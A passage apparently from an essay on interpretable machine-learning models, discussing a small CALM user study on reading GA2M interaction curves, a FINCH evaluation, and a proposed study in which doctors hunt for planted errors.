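This is a serious problem for the claim that a GA2M stays readable because people can look at its heatmaps. However, the study was small, its authors were testing their own model, and they didn't vary the order of the two displays, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. Even with the curves, people got nearly half the answers wrong. In CALM, changing the hour can also switch another feature to a different curve. For instance, moving from 6 to 7 in the morning changes which temperature curve applies, and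 the prediction can jump by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's curve shows.

Interactions are hard to display for other models too. In an evaluation of *FINCH* (2025), a tool for explaining black-box models, participants who were all experienced in machine learning found the display of interaction effects the most difficult part.

The CALM study tested whether people can work out a model's response from a plot. Participants didn't have to find faults or make decisions, and the apartment experiments suggest that people who are good at working out a model's response may not be better at either. To test fault-finding directly, researchers could plant errors like the asthma rule in a model, show some doctors its curves and others only its predictions, and count how many errors each group finds.
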